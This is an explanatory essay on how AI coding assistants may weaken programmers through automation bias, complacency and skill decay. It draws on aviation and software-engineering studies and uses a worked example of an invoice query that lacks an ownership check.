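# How AI coding assistants can weaken programmers: automation bias, complacency and skill decay

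## Three ways an AI coding assistant can weaken a programmer's work

An AI coding assistant is a tool that writes or changes program code on request. Researchers worry about three possible effects on programmers who use these tools. Programmers may accept wrong code because the AI proposed it (automation bias). They may check the AI's code less than its error rate and the stakes warrant (complacency). And they may lose abilities they no longer practise (skill decay).

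Automation bias, complacency and skill decay can all leave the same fault in a finished program, so they are easy to confuse. But they have different causes and need different remedies. A clearer warning on the screen might help someone who trusts the AI too much, but it does little for someone who has forgotten what the warning means. All three ideas are decades older than AI coding tools, and much of what researchers know about them comes from pilots, soldiers, doctors and students in laboratories. Those findings may or may not apply to programmers.

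### What the assistants do, and what they leave to the programmer

Coding assistants come in several kinds. A completion tool suggests the next few words or lines while the programmer types, and the programmer accepts the suggestion or keeps typing. In a chat, the programmer describes a problem and gets back code to copy, usually with an explanation. An agent takes a goal, such as "let customers download their invoices", then plans the change, edits the files, runs the program and its tests, and keeps going until the result seems to work. DORA's *Survey Questions*, a questionnaire from a research programme on software delivery, also lists a "collaborative" mode, in which people use AI to make broad, coordinated changes to code. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes the move from completion to agents as a redistribution of work between developers and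 machines, not just an increase in what machines can generate.

By late 2026 that redistribution has gone a long way. For *AI Coding Agents* (2026), JetBrains, which sells programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July. About 90% used agents at work at least weekly, and 68% used them daily. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports lower daily use, 37% in an April survey, up from 14% the year before. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), the same developers estimated that agents had written about 47% of their previous month's code outright, and that they themselves had written about 38% with some AI help and 27% by hand. (The shares add up to more than 100% because people chose from ranges.) One in five wrote no code without AI.

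The programmer's work has shifted from writing code to specifying it beforehand and reviewing it afterward. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) describes developers who set out what they want in a plain-language file, hand the implementation to an agent, and step in to refine the instructions or correct failures. An engineer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said that writing code had become effortless but "we put a lot of effort into reviewing it". In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders reported in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A vendor of AI review tools paid for the survey and has an interest in the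 result, but independent interviews suggest the same. One developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) described having only a "very surface level" understanding of code that somebody or something else had written.

Agents have also given programmers the job of approving actions. An agent may ask permission to run a command or read a file, which can have effects that never show up in the code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. These are all self-reports, and they are better evidence of where programmers now direct their attention than of how well they use it.

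### Where the three ideas come from

Psychologists first studied automation bias in pilots. By the 1990s, flight computers were advising pilots as well as steering, and researchers working with NASA noticed that the advice led to its own kind of mistake. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used airline-style scenarios to test pilots of "glass cockpits", where computer screens replace dials. They defined the bias as the errors people make when they use automated cues as a shortcut instead of actively seeking and weighing information. These can be errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, or errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it or despite evidence against it.

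An experiment that Skitka reported to NASA in *Automation* shows both. Eighty undergraduates flew a simple simulated aircraft, steering with a joystick while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid sometimes failed and that the gauges never did. The aid stayed silent on six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, against 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Although the aid added errors that would not otherwise have occurred, students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against about 84 for students without it.

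The term is now used well beyond aviation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it to AI in almost the same sense. A programmer with automation bias favours the assistant's output over other available evidence, and so adopts the assistant's errors.

The term "complacency" comes from research on people who monitor automated systems. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people steer and manage fuel by hand in a flight simulation while an automated routine watched for malfunctions. The routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions for some participants, while for others its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed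 failures very well, whatever the routine's reliability. The experiment therefore ties complacency to constant reliability combined with other work competing for attention. A programmer with several agents running and a queue of changes to review plausibly meets both conditions, although the experiment didn't involve programming.

The concept of skill decay comes from a different field, research on training. Arthur, Day and colleagues (2007), in *Decay, Transfer, and the Reacquisition of a Complex Skill*, a report for the US Air Force, define it as the loss or weakening of trained skills or knowledge after a period of nonuse. Their examples are military reservists who train once or twice a year and disaster teams that may go years without a disaster. Skills decay more the longer they go unused. There is now a large body of evidence for decay in general, and *Procedural skill retention and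 decay* (2025) pools 1,344 results from 457 reports. But that review covers skills with a physical component, and programming involves little physical skill beyond typing.

### One missing permission check

Suppose a company shows its customers their invoices on a website, and an agent writes the database query that fetches an invoice by its number:

`SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = 4071`

The query lacks a permission check to make sure the invoice belongs to the logged-in customer, and nothing else in the program supplies one. A customer who changes 4071 to 4072 in the browser's address bar will see another customer's invoice. The tests still pass because every test logs in as the invoice's owner. Three programmers, Ruth, Tomas and Ines, each get this change to review, and each approves it.

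A security scanner warns Ruth that the query does not check ownership. The agent's summary says that another part of the program already handles access. Ruth reads both and accepts the summary. This is a clear case of automation bias because she had the contrary evidence in front of her.

Tomas's fault is complacency. He never opens the file because the agent's work has been fine all week, the tests pass, and he has eleven other changes waiting.

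Ines opens the file and reads the query twice. She is neither hurried nor especially trusting, but she doesn't notice that the ownership condition is missing. A few years ago she wrote such queries every day and would have added the condition without thinking. She has lost that ability through skill decay. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of the risks of leaving implementation to AI, suggests that developers who delegate more may gradually lose the skills needed to assess security-critical code, though it presents this as a risk rather than a measured effect.

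The line between Ruth and Tomas is less settled than the example suggests. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) would count both as automation bias. Ruth shows the strong form, in which a person knows of the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. Tomas shows the weak form, in which a person never consults evidence that was easy to reach. The paper says this form resembles complacency, and researchers still dispute whether bias and complacency are distinct. The paper's cases come from aviation, medicine and war, but its distinction between ignoring known evidence and failing to look for it fits code review well enough.

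Dissanayake and colleagues observed programmers resembling these three reviewers in a laboratory study. They gave 36 people Python programming tasks and a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it contained a deliberately planted fault that the automatic checks missed. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent faults, and were often highly confident when they did. Some had run only generic checks, others never produced the evidence that would have exposed the fault, and others had such evidence and misread it. A count of missed faults would not distinguish between these people. Even with the more detailed observations, some cases remain ambiguous, since a person who misreads evidence of a fault might be deferring to the agent, like Ruth, or might no longer understand what the evidence means, like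 Ines.

### The removal test

One way to tell skill decay from automation bias and complacency is to take the AI away. Without it, a person no longer shows bias or complacency, but the skill they lost is still gone. This distinction comes from *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024), a theoretical article with no data of its own.

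To apply the test to the invoice query, we would switch off the assistant and give Ruth, Tomas and Ines a query that a human colleague wrote with the same condition missing. Ruth has no AI summary to weigh against the scanner's warning, so she heeds it. Tomas has no agent to rely on, so he reads the code and finds the fault. Ines misses it again. Of the three, only Ines's unaided performance, meaning how well she does with the AI switched off, has got worse.

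The prediction about bias is true almost by definition, because nobody can wrongly follow an aid that is not there. Skitka made the same observation about errors of commission in the flight experiment. The prediction about complacency depends on human habits and could fail. Someone who has skimmed code for a year may keep skimming for a while after the agent is gone. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) raises a similar difficulty about doctors. A clinician used to step-by-step prompts from an AI may keep reasoning one step at a time when the prompts stop, instead of planning ahead. That clinician would do badly on a removal test without having forgotten any medicine. A poor unaided score is therefore consistent with skill decay but does not prove it.

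Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes an example of skill decay in accounting. A 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues looked at accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their job.

The test also can't distinguish skill decay from failure to acquire skill, because it measures only what people can do now, not what they could do before. In skill decay, a person loses an ability they once had, such as Ines's habit of checking ownership. In failure to acquire skill, which Greengrass and some others call never-skilling, the person never gained the ability because the AI did the work that would have taught it.

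### Why AI might cost more skill than an autopilot

Most pilots can still fly after decades of autopilot use, but Macnamara and colleagues expect AI assistants to erode skill more than autopilots do.

First, people can lose practice at part of a task while still doing the task as a whole, and the skills that depend on thinking tend to fade more than the physical ones. The main illustration is a 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues of pilots who had trained to fly by hand and then spent most of their careers with high levels of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were rusty but largely intact. They did much worse at keeping track of where the aircraft was, remembering what came next, and recognising and handling instrument failures.

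The second step is that an AI assistant takes over judgement as well as routine control. An autopilot follows rules that its engineers wrote, mostly for routine control, and typically returns control to the pilot when conditions leave the normal range. An AI assistant recognises patterns, weighs possible outcomes and often steers the user towards a particular action. Using one is a form of cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a tool. If judgement is also the skill that fades fastest without practice, then the AI removes the practice people most need.

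In 2024 this was still only a reasonable inference. Macnamara and colleagues knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills, and their own examples were radiologists and surgeons. The difference between AI assistants and autopilots also looks like one of degree, since the pilots in Casner's study had already lost some of their thinking skills to ordinary automation. Researchers have since begun to measure the effects of AI itself. Scientific American describes doctors in Poland who found fewer precancerous growths without their AI tool than they had before it was introduced, and software engineers who learned less from a coding task when they had an AI assistant.

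The effect on a programmer's skill depends largely on the kind of assistant. Someone using a completion tool may still decide that the invoice query needs an ownership condition, and the tool saves some typing. Someone who gives an agent a one-sentence goal leaves that decision to the agent and exercises judgement only in review. It is unclear whether review is enough practice. Ines reads code every working day, which might maintain her skill. Her skill might equally slip without her noticing, because she has never stopped doing the job. The argument from autopilots cannot settle this, because it does not show whether reading a query exercises the same ability as writing one.

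## Automation bias: accepting a wrong suggestion

Automation bias probably begins when a programmer reviews a suggested query instead of writing one, because they see an answer before they have formed their own view of the problem. The AI's suggestion usually looks competent, and it influences what they take the problem to be. By the time a failing test or a warning in the documentation turns up, they already half believe the AI's answer.

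### How a wrong suggestion gets through

The timing depends partly on how people set up their tools. An AI reviewer can show its comments before or after a person has read the change. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, tried two versions of an AI reviewer built for the study, one that presented its review upfront and one that answered questions on demand. The upfront version gives people less chance to form their own view, but the developers mostly preferred it, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

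Once people have seen an answer, their later judgements tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. In programming, an AI's suggestion can anchor a person's view of what the task requires. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave security-related programming tasks to 47 people, 33 of whom had an AI assistant. One participant asked the assistant for encryption code. The code encrypted the message correctly but did not return the authentication tag, a short value that lets the recipient check that nobody has altered the message. The participant assumed that the task didn't need a tag because the AI's code didn't return one.

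Anchoring on a suggestion can also make programmers overlook something they already know. In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched a developer approve a suggestion from GitHub Copilot, run into an error, realise the approach was wrong and write the function by hand. The developer said, "This suggestion kinda threw me off."

The AI's code also tends to look like the work of someone who knows the subject. One of Perry's participants trusted the assistant because "it used library functions". Another, who was weak in JavaScript, trusted it to know the language better. Zhou and colleagues suggest that speed and fluency create an illusion of correctness. That is plausible, since an unsafe query can be as tidy as a safe one. But neither study varied how fluent the code looked, so the effect of fluency on programmers is still mostly a guess.

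Some programmers accept a wrong suggestion because they don't look for evidence against it, while others see the evidence and explain it away. For a task on digital signatures, the assistant in Perry's study often chose libraries whose own documentation flags them as insecure, and many participants accepted the result without checking further. One participant submitted the code after it passed tests that checked only whether it worked. In Zhou's study, a developer got an error from ChatGPT code for reading a file. She ran copies of the same code repeatedly and blamed the environment before noticing that the file path was wrong.

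Skitka tried to find out which of these is the usual pattern. Seventy students imagined that they were pilots with a failing engine. The flight computer indicated that one engine was failing, while the gauges indicated the other. Each student made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, as the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges varied. If people discount evidence that contradicts a computer, the students should have favoured the computer even when they could see both sources. On average they showed no preference for either, and they generally followed whichever source was more reliable. Another 69 students also showed no preference in a scenario about a car's warning system. Skitka took this to mean that people follow wrong advice because they act before checking anything else, not because they check and then dismiss what they find. That fits the original definition by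 Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues replace an active search for information.

It is hard to say how far this applies to programming. The students had exact percentages and two equally prominent messages. A programmer may have to weigh a failed test against a confident paragraph explaining that the test is out of date, without percentages to go by.

### Following bad advice, and missing what the AI missed

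The invoice query can go wrong through either kind of error that the flight researchers distinguished. Ruth made an error of commission when she acted on the agent's mistaken summary.

For an error of omission, suppose a colleague wrote the query and an AI reviewer checked it before Ruth did. The AI reviewer comments on a vague variable name and a missing test but doesn't mention ownership. Ruth fixes the name, adds the test and approves the change. None of the AI's advice was wrong, but she assumed there was no problem with ownership because the AI hadn't mentioned one.

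The error a programmer risks therefore depends largely on the AI's job. If the AI writes the code, the programmer may accept a faulty suggestion, which is an error of commission. If it reviews the code, the programmer may miss faults that it doesn't report. A team that uses AI for both jobs faces both risks in the same change. For example, an agent may leave out the ownership check, an AI reviewer may not notice, and a person may then approve the change.

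### Counting only the errors that the AI adds

People also write and approve bad code without any help. A measure of automation bias has to subtract those errors:

*excess error rate = how often people accept a fault when the AI proposes it − how often comparable people make or miss the same fault unaided*

For errors of omission, the first term is how often people miss a fault that the AI failed to flag. Suppose 100 programmers receive the invoice query from an agent, and 40 approve it without the ownership check. Another 100 programmers of similar experience do the same job without AI, and 25 leave the check out. The excess is 15 percentage points, and the other 25 points reflect how easy the check is to forget.

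Companies often have data on the acceptance rate, which is the share of the AI's suggestions that people keep, but this does not measure automation bias. Suppose two programmers each receive 100 suggestions, ten of them wrong, and each accept 90. If one rejects the ten wrong suggestions and the other rejects ten good ones, their acceptance rates are the same, but the second programmer has accepted every wrong suggestion.

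In Skitka's flight experiment, the omission rate was 41% with the aid and 3% without it (Aviation Today, 2000), a difference of 38 percentage points.

The published rate of 65% for commission errors has no baseline subtracted, because the students without an aid had no directives to follow. The rate is still striking, and nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong directives. In programming, it is easier to compare work done with and without an assistant, because people also write insecure queries on their own.

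The aid was right about 94% of the time, but the students guessed, on average, that it was right about 81% of the time. They made errors by following it even though they underestimated its accuracy, so an inflated view of that accuracy cannot fully explain the errors. Students who made more errors were also more likely to say that the aid made them more accurate and that it took over responsibility for watching the gauges.

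Professional pilots have also acted on false automated warnings. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a cockpit display showed a false engine fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all of them shut the engine down anyway, though they later said on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In a study by other researchers, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists. If the shutdown was a mistake, as the article implies, the equipment raised the rate of commission errors by 50 percentage points.

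### Insecure code with and without an assistant

Perry and colleagues randomly assigned people to work with or without an assistant that used Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Everyone could search the web. The experiment is still useful because it had a comparison group, though the model's age makes it mainly of historical interest. Two thirds of the participants were undergraduates, and only 15% were professionals.

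The gap was clearest in the encryption task, where about 51% of people with the assistant wrote insecure code, compared with 14% of those without it. The group without the assistant was small, so that 14% was only two people.

The best-known result concerns the database task, where participants had to add a student's name and age to a table. The assistant often built the query by inserting the name directly into the command, which lets an attacker type database commands into the name field (an SQL injection). According to the paper's text, 36% of the AI group and 7% of the others wrote code vulnerable to this attack. But its breakdown of the answers shows 21% of the unaided group with insecure code, which would cut the gap from 29 points to 15. The overall result is also less firm than the paper's abstract suggests. People with AI wrote secure code less often on four of the five tasks, but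 when the researchers pooled the tasks and allowed for experience, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Within the AI group, those who wrote insecure code trusted the assistant more. On a task about restricting access to files, their average trust rating was 4.0, against 1.5 for people whose code was secure. Trust may have led people to accept bad code, or people who spotted a fault may have lost trust. The ratings were collected too late to show which happened. In the AI group, 87% of secure answers involved substantial changes to what the AI had produced.

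Other evidence from the same period pointed to a smaller effect. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) had 58 student programmers build a shopping list in C, a language in which small mistakes with memory can open security holes. Students with AI produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than students without it. Perry's C task showed no clear difference in security. The size of the effect seems to depend a good deal on the task and on which mistakes the model tends to make.

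*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) studied 44 professional developers working on security tasks with and without GitHub Copilot. They produced more working code with Copilot, but it gave them only limited help in making the code secure. Although the researchers had told them that security would be evaluated, only a few explicitly considered it when using Copilot, and many did not recognise that their finished code was insecure. The study shows that the false sense of security Perry found among students also occurs among professionals, though it does not show that Copilot made their code less secure.

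All these experiments compare people with and without an assistant, rather than people who did and didn't receive a particular wrong suggestion. Some assistant users never received the bad code, and others may have missed the right answer because they asked the AI instead of searching the web, as Perry and colleagues suspected on the file task. Researchers can avoid the first problem by planting the same fault for every participant. Dissanayake and colleagues did this in 2026 with silent faults in an agent's code, which participants often missed. To measure how much more often people miss faults when an agent is involved, researchers also need a group that faces the same faults without one.

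### How often programmers act on bias

Zhou and colleagues tried to measure bias in ordinary work. They recorded seven students and seven professionals for an hour each as they worked on projects of their own choosing, used whatever AI tools they liked and thought aloud. The researchers divided the recordings into 2,013 actions, such as reading code, editing it or writing a prompt, and judged 983 of them (48.8%) to involve at least one cognitive bias. Of the 808 actions that involved AI, they judged 456 (56.4%) to be biased. For the remaining actions the figure works out at about 44%. (The paper's abstract presents 56.4% as the AI's share of all biased actions, but by the paper's own counts that share is 46%.)

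The 48.8% figure covers many kinds of bias, so it is not a rate of automation bias. The researchers began with a list of 239 named biases, cut it to 90 with the help of a cognitive psychologist, and sorted those into 15 categories, of which they observed 13. Many have little to do with trusting a machine too much. "Humanization" includes thanking a chatbot, and "self-preference" covers people who wrongly favour their own code over the AI's, which is close to the opposite problem.

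Automation bias itself appears in only one category, "Suggester Preference", which means favouring suggestions from a more systematic or automated source without evidence that it performs better. This category accounts for 102 of the 808 AI-related actions (12.6%) and was seen in ten of the 14 developers. One of them, building a web dashboard, did not want to deal with HTML and pasted in ChatGPT's complete solution without reviewing it. When it failed, he did the same with another AI tool until he had a version that ran without errors. The category also includes deference to authority and the halo effect, in which one good quality colours a person's whole opinion, so it does not measure automation bias alone. Some automation bias may also be counted under the most common category, "Instant Gratification", which includes accepting AI code without reflection because it runs.

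The labels also rest on judgement. Two researchers, who could see from the recordings which actions involved AI, assigned the biases and resolved disagreements through discussion. They could label an action biased even if it left no fault in the code. The closest thing to an outcome measure was whether the developer later undid, redid or discarded the work, which happened with 22% of the Suggester Preference actions, compared with 29% of all AI-related actions. Developers may have kept more of the Suggester Preference work because the suggestions were good, or because nobody checked them.

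The researchers also tried an older set of ten bias categories, which an earlier team had used on developers working without AI. By those categories, 47% of actions were biased, compared with 46% in the earlier study. The people and projects were different, so the comparison is loose, but it gives little reason to think that AI has made programmers more biased overall. The kind of bias may have changed, but 14 people are too few to tell how much.

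### When the AI reviews the code

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring errors of omission. The researchers planted 48 problems, ranging from misleading comments to logic bugs, in 12 small programs. They collected 72 reviews from 29 developers, all but one of them working professionals. The developers wrote a third of the reviews from scratch and another third starting from a review by OpenAI's GPT-4. For the rest, they started from a review that the researchers had written to name every planted problem and presented as AI-generated.

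Without help, reviewers found a median of 50% of the planted problems. With GPT-4's review, they also found 50%, although that review already listed 42% of the problems on average, so they added very little to it. If a reviewer who finds half the problems worked independently of an aid that finds 42%, together they would find about 71%. That estimate is generous because people and AI often spot the same easy problems, but 50% is still far below it.

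Reviewers who started from GPT-4's review mostly stayed near the lines it had marked. Between them, they commented on 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 for those who started from scratch. The reviewers who used GPT-4's review reported more problems in total, but the extra ones were mostly minor. In one program, the code for converting numbers to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of base 16. GPT-4's review did not mention this, so a reviewer who checked only its comments would have missed the bug.

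This is good evidence that the AI redirected reviewers' attention, but weaker evidence that it caused omission errors. To establish that, we would need to know how often each group found the problems GPT-4 had missed, which may have been harder to find. Overall, reviewers found as many of the planted problems with the aid as without it, so it did no measurable harm, but they lost most of the benefit of having a second reviewer.

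The experiment is another example of why acceptance rates mislead. Reviewers who received the complete list typically kept every item, and they were right to, because all the items were correct.

AI reviewers have improved a lot since GPT-4. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested review agents on 1,000 changes to public software, each containing a bug that people had confirmed. The best agent named the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time, up from 47.7% for a model from five months earlier. These agents worked alone, so the results don't directly show how people use them. Better agents leave fewer bugs for people to miss, but they may also lead people to check less. The agents did worse on large changes, on private company code, and on bugs that depend on code elsewhere in the program. The missing ownership check in the invoice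 query is one such bug, because a reviewer can't tell from the query alone whether another part of the program does the check.

### Who accepts the AI's mistakes

The largest of these experiments involved no programming. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control which ones were wrong.

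A worker's general attitude to AI mattered more than anything the researchers varied. Among the workers who had filled in a questionnaire about AI and automation a week earlier, those with favourable views accepted more of the wrong figures. The sceptics were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures.

Half the workers saw three correct figures from the AI first and half saw three wrong ones, but the two groups did equally well on the next seven. This is evidence against the idea that people quickly form a view of an AI's reliability and then stick to it, at least over ten screens. The comparison does not test whether workers anchored on each answer, because all of them saw the AI's figure before giving a verdict.

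Workers rejected slightly fewer figures when they had to supply the right number for each one they rejected. Rejecting an agent's change also makes extra work for programmers, who usually have to prompt it again or write the code by hand.

The workers caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or year, but only 31% of mistakes that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. It is unclear whether the AI caused them to miss the other 69%, because every worker in the experiment saw an AI figure. People working from the tables alone might have misapplied the same rules just as often.

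## Complacency: checking less than the risk warrants

The online workers who checked emissions figures had no other task and had to judge every figure they were shown. Programmers usually have other work waiting and can approve a change without opening it, as Tomas did with the invoice query. Whether that made him complacent depends on how often the agent makes mistakes, how much harm a mistake would do, and what else he could have done with the time.

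### How checking falls off

People seem to stop watching a machine when it gives them no trouble and something else needs their attention. In the 1993 flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants had to steer and manage fuel while monitoring an automated routine over four 30-minute sessions. Monitoring was probably the easiest of these jobs to neglect, because the aircraft would soon drift if they stopped steering, but they would see nothing unusual if they stopped checking the routine until it missed a malfunction.

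The participants whose routine had constant reliability did much worse at catching its failures. They included some whose routine always detected only a low percentage of malfunctions. Consistent performance may make people less watchful even when it is mediocre, perhaps because nothing prompts them to revise their opinion of the machine.

Parasuraman and colleagues presented this as the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. In an earlier simulation, published by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1989, people watched for conflicts between aircraft, with or without a computer aid that occasionally missed one. The researchers expected people with the aid to be less alert and to detect fewer of the conflicts it missed, but the results did not support this. The two findings may be compatible, because the FAA's participants had a monitoring task, and people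 in the 1993 experiment noticed failures very well when monitoring was their only task.

Code review differs from both simulations because the code remains available to check. A pilot who looks away can miss a brief malfunction on a gauge, but a missing ownership check is still there an hour later. A programmer's lapse is therefore more often a decision to skim or skip than a moment of inattention, though a busy day can affect that decision much as it affects attention.

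Some evidence suggests that people check AI output less when they trust it more. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) cites two findings from 2025. Lee and colleagues found that people with more confidence in generative AI put less effort into critical thinking, while people with more confidence in their own ability at the task did more of it. Welter and colleagues found that developers accept an AI's suggestions with less scrutiny than a human partner's. Neither finding shows that people checked too little, because someone with good reason to trust a tool should check it less.

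### How accurate an aid has to be

According to Macnamara and colleagues, the human-factors researchers Wickens and Dixon found in 2007 that people using an aid that is less than about 70% accurate tend to do worse than people with no aid, at least under high workload. Some users kept relying on such aids even though they performed worse with them.

The often-repeated 70% figure is much less precise than it sounds. Wickens and Dixon drew on 16 studies in which people could see all the information the aid used, knew that it made mistakes, and could be compared with people who had no aid. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the FAA with a more rigorous method and 12 studies. They estimated the threshold at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%, so the data are compatible with a threshold near 40% as well as one near 70%.

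Rein and colleagues then tried to determine whether a tool that warns air traffic controllers about possible conflicts was accurate enough to help. The answer depended on whether they gave the tool credit for the pairs of aircraft it correctly ignored. Its accuracy was above the whole confidence interval if they counted every such pair and below the whole interval if they counted none. The same problem applies equally to coding assistants.

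Suppose an agent writes 200 lines of code and leaves out the ownership check. Counted by lines, its work is more than 99% correct, but the change as a whole is wrong. Whether an assistant falls above or below 70% therefore depends on what is counted. The 70% estimate is also based on aids that help a person detect or diagnose something, so it may not hold for a tool that does the work itself.

Programmers could not use even a firm threshold to decide how much to check, because it marks only the point where people do better with an aid than without one. They can be well above that point and still check too little. Skitka's students responded correctly to more events with the flight aid than without it, but with it they missed far more of the events it did not flag.

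### When skipping a check is sensible

Some researchers object to the word "complacency". Moray and Inagaki wrote in 2000 that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations by the consultancy Aerossurance). Moray argued that even an ideal monitor misses things, because nobody can look everywhere at once. Before we call someone complacent, we need to know how much checking would have been optimal.

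For code review, a rough standard is easy to write down. A check is worth making when

*chance of a fault × cost of missing it × chance that the check catches it > cost of the check*

Suppose that 5% of an agent's changes contain a fault, that a missed fault takes 180 minutes to repair later, and that reading a change takes four minutes and catches 60% of faults. Each reading then saves an average of 0.05 × 180 × 0.6 = 5.4 minutes of repair, which is more than the four minutes it takes. If the agent improves and only 2% of its changes are faulty, each reading saves only 2.16 minutes and takes more time than it saves. The break-even fault rate is about 3.7%.

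With these numbers, a count of missed faults can't show whether a reviewer is complacent. At the 5% fault rate, a reviewer who reads every change still misses 40% of the faults, so two in every 100 changes go out with a fault. At the 2% rate, a reviewer who sensibly reads nothing also lets two in 100 through. Neither is complacent by this standard, because both check as much as the risk warrants.

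The standard also applies to how closely to read. Suppose a two-minute skim catches 40% of faults. At the 5% fault rate, it saves 3.6 minutes on average, for a net gain of 1.6 minutes, compared with 1.4 for the full reading. Skimming is slightly better here, though a manager watching the reviewer might take it for carelessness.

Tomas was still wrong to treat a query that fetches private records like everything else in his queue. Three hours of repairs might be acceptable for a misaligned button, but the invoice query exposes customers' bills to strangers. If a leak like that would take the company five working days, or 2,400 minutes, to deal with, a four-minute reading saves time on average as long as more than about one such change in 360 has a fault of this kind. He would have had to look at the change, at least briefly, to know that it needed closer checking.

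The fault rate is the hardest number to find. Tomas relied on a good week, which is weaker evidence than it feels. If 5% of an agent's changes are faulty and the faults are independent, 20 changes in a row will all be clean 36% of the time. A reviewer who catches only 60% of faults will find none in 20 changes about 54% of the time. Each clean run makes the next check seem less worthwhile, and someone who stops checking also stops finding out whether the fault rate has changed. An occasional check also provides information about the agent, so it is worth somewhat more than the formula implies.

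The chance of catching a fault also depends on the reviewer's skill, which may decline. The reviewer spends the four minutes, but a missed fault often harms someone else, such as a colleague, a customer or the company. A reviewer might therefore skip a check that would have been well worth making for everyone else, and this would be a problem of incentives as much as of attention.

### Whether complacency and bias are one problem

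Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argue in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention plays a central role in both. In the research they reviewed, experts as well as beginners showed both problems. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and training or instructions did not prevent automation bias. If people made these errors only because they did not know the machine could fail, telling them should have helped. It didn't, which gives some support to an explanation based on attention, though other explanations would also fit.

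On this account, Ruth and Tomas may differ mainly in how much attention they gave. Tomas gave the query none, while Ruth gave the scanner's warning a little, perhaps too little to grasp that it contradicted the agent's summary. This fits Skitka's engine scenarios quite well, where the trouble often seemed to start before anyone compared the evidence.

But attention may not explain every case. If Ruth understood the warning and still believed the summary, she looked at the right things but weighed them badly.

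In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) make the more basic criticism that complacency is a label and not an explanation. If a manager says that Tomas missed the fault because he was complacent, and the only evidence for his complacency is that he missed the fault, the explanation is circular. The label also keeps attention on what Tomas failed to do, and away from the eleven other changes in his queue and the tests that only log in as the invoice's owner.

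This criticism seems right about how people often use "complacency" after an accident. It is weaker against the 1993 experiment, in which researchers set the conditions in advance and compared how well people detected failures under each. The attentional account can also be tested, because it predicts that people will miss more failures when other tasks compete with monitoring. The criticism is stronger against anyone who explains a missed fault by "inattention" without measuring attention, since that only replaces one label with another.

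The distinction is still useful in practice. A researcher can often observe whether a programmer looked at the available evidence and, separately, what the programmer did after seeing it. This difference matters even if both errors have the same cause. A clearer warning might have helped Ruth, but Tomas would not have seen it because he never opened the file. In this sense, "complacency" means that someone checked less than was worthwhile, and it implies nothing about their character or state of mind.

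### Measuring how much programmers check

The simplest measure is whether a programmer opened the changed files and ran or read the relevant tests, which an editor can log. This would identify Tomas, but it would miss someone who opened the file and scrolled straight to the bottom. It also doesn't distinguish a useful test from one that couldn't have exposed the fault.

Eye tracking comes closer to measuring how carefully people check, because it shows which lines they looked at and for how long, but it doesn't show whether they understood them. Ines read the query twice, so eye-tracking data would probably have suggested that she was the most careful of the three reviewers.

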